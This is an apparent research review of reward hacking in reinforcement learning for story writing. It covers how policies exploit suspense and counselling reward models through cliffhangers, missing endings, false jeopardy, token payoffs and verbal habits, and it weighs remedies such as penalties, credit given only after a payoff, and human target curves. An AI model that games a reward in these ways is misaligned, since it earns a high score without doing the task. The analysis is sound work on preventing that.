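With penalties, the policy received lower rewards from the reward model, but its stories scored higher on the benchmark. The benchmark score still fell 1.6 points from its peak, so the penalties only slowed the decline.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the stories on EQ-Bench, so it may have favoured stories that avoided the faults it had named. When Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on a model that acts as a clinical counsellor, they confirmed the improvement with two other judges, but they report no such check for the stories. EQ-Bench also has no criterion for tension, so the higher score doesn't show that the stories became more suspenseful.

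The proposer found 15 faults in the stories. None of them concerns cliffhangers, missing endings, withheld facts or a menacing tone. These four come closest to the tactics that a suspense reward might encourage:

| Fault | Training step when the penalty began | Similar tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes become cosmic, as with a sheep that keeps a continent from being destroyed | 40 | Stakes inflated in words |
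| An opponent gives in after one short speech | 95 | An obstacle removed at no cost |
| A late twist reveals that the hero's guilty act secretly saved lives | 135 | A dilemma that turns out not to matter |
| Each explanation raises another question, which leads to another explanation | 180 | Mechanical withholding |

Several of the other penalties apply to stories that run on too long. A suspense scorer is more likely to reward stories with no ending, so copying these penalties into a suspense run could further encourage the policy to stop early. Developers should base the penalties on problems they find in their own stories.

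Dynalize would also miss some suspense tactics. The proposer looks for differences between high-scoring and low-scoring stories, so it may overlook a cliffhanger that ends all 16 stories for a prompt. A developer can partly solve this by putting penalties for known tactics in the buffer before training starts. The judge reads one story at a time, so it also can't tell whether the next chapter of a serial will drop a thread.

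Even when the proposer finds a habit, it finds it late. In the counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose as it had in training without penalties, until a penalty covered that opening. Common habits became rarer once penalties covered them but did not disappear. By the end of training, replies averaged more than four of the listed faults without penalties and fewer than two with Dynalize.

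The size of the penalty may be one reason the common habits survived. Baldo and colleagues set it at 0.5 for every fault and don't report measuring how much reward each fault gained or how often the judge was wrong. If the judge caught 70% of faults and had a 10% false-alarm rate, a penalty of 0.5 would outweigh only gains below 0.3.

### What retraining the reward model achieved

Baldo and colleagues tried correcting the reward model itself, but only for counselling. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies, each with a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original.

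The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% versus 78.5%). When a policy was trained on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The proposer found mostly different faults, although some old ones came back, including asking several questions at once. One new fault was extreme brevity, with replies such as "Night." Many of the original penalties had been for long-winded replies, so the correction may have gone too far.

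A reward model retrained to penalise cliffhangers could start to reward tidy endings that arrive too soon. Retraining may still be worthwhile, but the developer should expect new exploits and repeat the audit.

Giving the reward model more context didn't prevent exploitation either. In another counselling run, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation, and the reward model scored each new reply with the earlier ones as context. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. The experiment used conversations rather than stories, but it suggests that giving a reward model the earlier chapters of a serial won't be enough to prevent exploitation.

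### Giving credit for tension only after the payoff

The developer can withhold the reward for a threat until the story resolves it, rather than reward the unresolved threat and try to cancel that reward with a penalty.

There is a model for this in work on reasoning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, trained language models to criticize and revise their drafts before giving a final text. Their reward has two parts. The answer reward, R_a, is 1 if a judge prefers the final text to a strong reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the reference wins. The process reward, R_p, rates each passage of self-criticism. A passage earns +1 if it identifies a real problem, suggests a suitable revision and leads to that change in the final text, and −1 otherwise. R_p is the average of these ratings. The total is

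reward = α × R_a + (1 − α) × R_p, if R_a is above 0

reward = R_a, otherwise

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The condition prevents the model from earning credit for impressive self-criticism that leads to a poor text.

Adding the process reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench from 82.22 to 83.80 and shortened its reasoning by about 20%. However, Liu and colleagues didn't test the process reward without the condition, so we don't know how much the condition helped.

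In a suspense reward, the tension score would replace R_p, and a check for the payoff would replace R_a. The simplest version averages the scores of the passages before the payoff and gives zero if the payoff never comes. The earlier story, whose four passages scored 6, 8, 9 and 2, would get the average of the first three, or 7.67. Without the last passage, it would get zero. The calm ending no longer lowers the average, so the policy can't raise its reward by cutting it.

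The formula from *R2-Write* can score a text that ties with the reference lower than one that loses to it. If α is 0.5, a text that ties but contains only bad self-criticism earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.25. If it had lost, it would have earned 0. A similar flaw in a suspense reward could give a story with a clumsy payoff a lower score than a story without one, so the tension score should never be negative.

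An all-or-nothing check can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from if none of the 16 stories for a prompt has a payoff. Partial credit would help. In an extension of Li and colleagues' story system, one model lists the five questions readers are most likely to have at each point, and another chooses whether the next segment should answer each question fully, answer it partly, give relevant information, or add nothing. A developer could use these options as a scale, giving a thread more credit as the story moves towards a full answer.

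For a serial, the developer would reward a cliffhanger only after a later chapter resolves it. The policy would then have to write several chapters before each update, which makes training slower and more expensive.

The policy would probably respond by writing token payoffs. A line such as "It had been the caretaker all along" might satisfy a careless judge without explaining anything, so the judge should have to quote the passage that answers the question and identify the earlier events it explains. The condition also does little to prevent false jeopardy, so a threat should earn credit only if it changes something in the story or comes close to doing so.

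### Matching a human suspense curve

Li and colleagues' story system replaces the maximum with a target that changes as the story unfolds. It gives the writing model the target in advance, then picks the candidate closest to it. The targets come from a predictor trained on 1,733 stories of 200 to 1,000 words, most of them fables. A developer who wants thrillers would need to collect thrillers and retrain the predictor.

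The researchers tested the system on the openings of 220 human stories. For each opening, they generated ten continuations and kept the one whose suspense curve was closest to the original story's. The table shows the average distance between the two curves, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Writing model | No guidance | Selection only | Target and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.30 | 7.40 | 7.32 |
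| GPT-5.5 | 7.34 | 6.51 | 6.31 |

The full system reduced the distance by 12% for Qwen and 14% for GPT-5.5. Most of the improvement came from choosing among six candidates, even when the writing model never saw the target. Simply telling GPT-5.5 to let suspense rise and fall naturally did not help.

They also adapted SWAG, an earlier system in which a model chooses from a fixed list of instructions for the next part of the story. SWAG's developers had noticed that GPT-4 chose "add suspense" too often and had adjusted their training data to compensate. With GPT-5.5 as the writer, the adapted SWAG increased the distance from the human curve to 12.64. Without the preference-training stage, the distance was 8.57, so preference training seems to have moved the suspense further from the human pattern.

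GPT-5.4-mini measured the human stories, chose among the candidates and scored the finished continuations. This weakens the target-curve results, because the system may partly have learned to match that model's scoring tendencies. Li and colleagues therefore showed readers a human continuation and two generated ones, and asked which generated one was closer to the human one in suspense. The majority of readers agreed with GPT-5.4-mini in 94 of 114 comparisons, or 82.5%. But the model's scores for the two generated continuations differed by more than 20 points in every comparison, so the test provides little evidence about smaller differences.

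Readers also rated the suspense of continuations for eight of the openings, and these ratings showed no improvement. On a scale from 1 to 9, the guided stories differed from the human curve by 1.10 points and the unguided ones by 0.92. With only eight openings, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues used the target to choose text and did not train the writing model on it. To turn it into a training reward, a developer could use

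reward = −(|s_1 − h_1| + |s_2 − h_2| + … + |s_n − h_n|) / n

where s is the measured suspense of each passage, h is the target and n is the number of passages. If the target is 6, 8, 9 and 2, the story that follows it exactly earns 0. The story with constant cliffhangers, which scored 7, 8, 8 and 8, earns −2.

The developer has to decide how to reward a story that stops early. If the formula uses only the passages that exist, the first story still earns 0 without its ending, so a cliffhanger does not lower the reward. If the formula also uses the last score, 9, for the missing passage, the cut-off story earns −1.75. Li and colleagues extend short curves this way for one of their other measurements.

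Their system predicts the target from the story so far, so a policy trained to match those predictions could learn to write dull openings that lead to low, easily matched targets. A target based only on the prompt would remove that incentive.

A story can follow the intended suspense curve and still contain false jeopardy, meaning danger that changes nothing. In one example, toys rescue a worm from sticky sap inside an apple tree. A hungry bird then appears, and the suspense rating jumps from 12 to 86. The bird strikes, a toy truck shields the worm, the bird loses interest, and the rating falls to 18. If an evaluator deleted the bird, the happy ending would stay the same. The researchers had asked for several suspense curves with a shared ending, so the example isn't a failure of their system.

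### Rewarding plans that predict a human chapter

The developer can avoid suspense scores by using a human author's next chapter as the standard. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, the policy reads information about a published novel, including a short synopsis of the next chapter, and writes a detailed plan for that chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then measures whether the plan makes the author's chapter easier to predict.

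The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.6, the improvement is 2%. The researchers convert this into a reward as follows:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
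| 2% or more | 1 |

The policy can't increase this reward by leaving out an ending, because the frozen model predicts the author's chapter. If the author resolves a threat, a plan that resolves it the same way should raise the reward. An invented secret or a false alarm usually won't, unless the author's chapter contains something similar.

The researchers trained the policy on about 1,000 chapters from 22 recent books and asked people who work in creative writing to compare the resulting chapters. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated that a reader would prefer the trained version to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each estimate comes from only 20 comparisons. The improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences, so it is a rough guide to quality. The researchers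 did not ask the readers about suspense.

The method's biggest limitation is that it needs a real next chapter, so it can't score an original story. It may also give no credit to a good plot that the author didn't choose. Because perplexity covers every word of the chapter, a plan might earn its reward by predicting names and style, even if it contributes little to suspense.

### Which remedy to use

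None of the four remedies works against every tactic.

| Remedy | What it discourages | How a policy might get round it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Any tactic the detector recognizes | Disguise the tactic | Better benchmark scores for stories |
| Credit after a payoff | Cliffhangers without answers, abandoned threads and empty hints | Write token payoffs | A small gain in general writing, with the condition itself untested |
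| Target curve | Constant high tension and, with the right formula, missing endings | Reach the target with urgent wording or false jeopardy | Closer curves according to a judge, but not according to readers |
| Human next chapter | Tactics that human authors don't use | Predict names and style instead of plot | Readers' preferences in small tests |

For original stories, a suspense reward should start by giving credit after a payoff, although the evidence alone might have led me to rank penalties first.

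It removes the incentive to stop early, whereas a penalty has to outweigh that incentive in every story. A target curve can then keep the policy from making every passage as tense as possible, and penalties can address the remaining exploits, mainly false jeopardy and urgent wording. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The next-chapter reward is better suited to an earlier stage, when the policy can train on existing books.

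### When the correction makes stories flat

All these remedies can go too far, because language models already tend to settle tension early. Sui and colleagues measured how far unpredictability fell in the ten stops after a peak. At the lowest point, *New Yorker* stories kept 52% of the peak on average, and stories by leading models kept 23%. Li and colleagues give a small example in which a girl on a crowded bus offers her seat to a woman with a baby. In the human story, the woman keeps protesting, while GPT-5.5 has her sit down at once. A heavy penalty on open questions would encourage more endings like GPT-5.5's.

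The penalty formula shows why the weight should be only a little above the minimum. Suppose the detector can't tell a deliberate open ending from an exploitative one, so it flags both 70% of the time, and the scorer overrates both by 0.4. With a penalty of 0.8, a story with a deliberate open ending averages 0.08 less than an ordinary honest story. With a penalty of 2, it averages 0.8 less. Either penalty makes exploitative endings average less than ordinary honest stories, but the larger one puts good open endings at ten times the disadvantage.

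Penalties can also add up until the policy avoids writing about danger altogether. In the reservoir example, the complete crossing scored 62 and the uneventful walk 26. If two detectors wrongly flag the complete crossing and each penalty is 30, its score falls to 2, and the algorithm will favour the walk. A cap on the total penalty would prevent this.

The rules should also vary with the genre and with the chapter's place in a serial. The table suggests some exemptions.

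| Type of text | What to allow | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Middle chapter of a serial | A cliffhanger | A later chapter that resolves it |
| Final chapter or complete thriller | Minor questions left open | An answer to the main question |
| Mystery | Important facts withheld until late | A solution that explains the clues |
| Ghost story | A threat that survives the ending | Earlier events that the threat has changed |
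| Literary short story | An outcome left unstated | Passages that support an answer, or a reason for having none |

The developer should take the genre and chapter number from the prompt. If the policy could choose them, it might label every story a ghost story or every chapter a middle chapter. Training must also include final chapters, or the policy will never have to resolve the threads it was allowed to leave open.

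Another option is to penalize a device only when it becomes too common. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but starting most replies that way is not. Their judge nevertheless penalizes each reply separately. A developer could instead compare the policy's stories with human ones in the same genre. If 20% of human ghost stories leave the threat at large and 45% of the policy's do, the penalty applies until the policy's share falls to 20%. The comparison should use human stories because the policy may have resolved everything too soon even before training.
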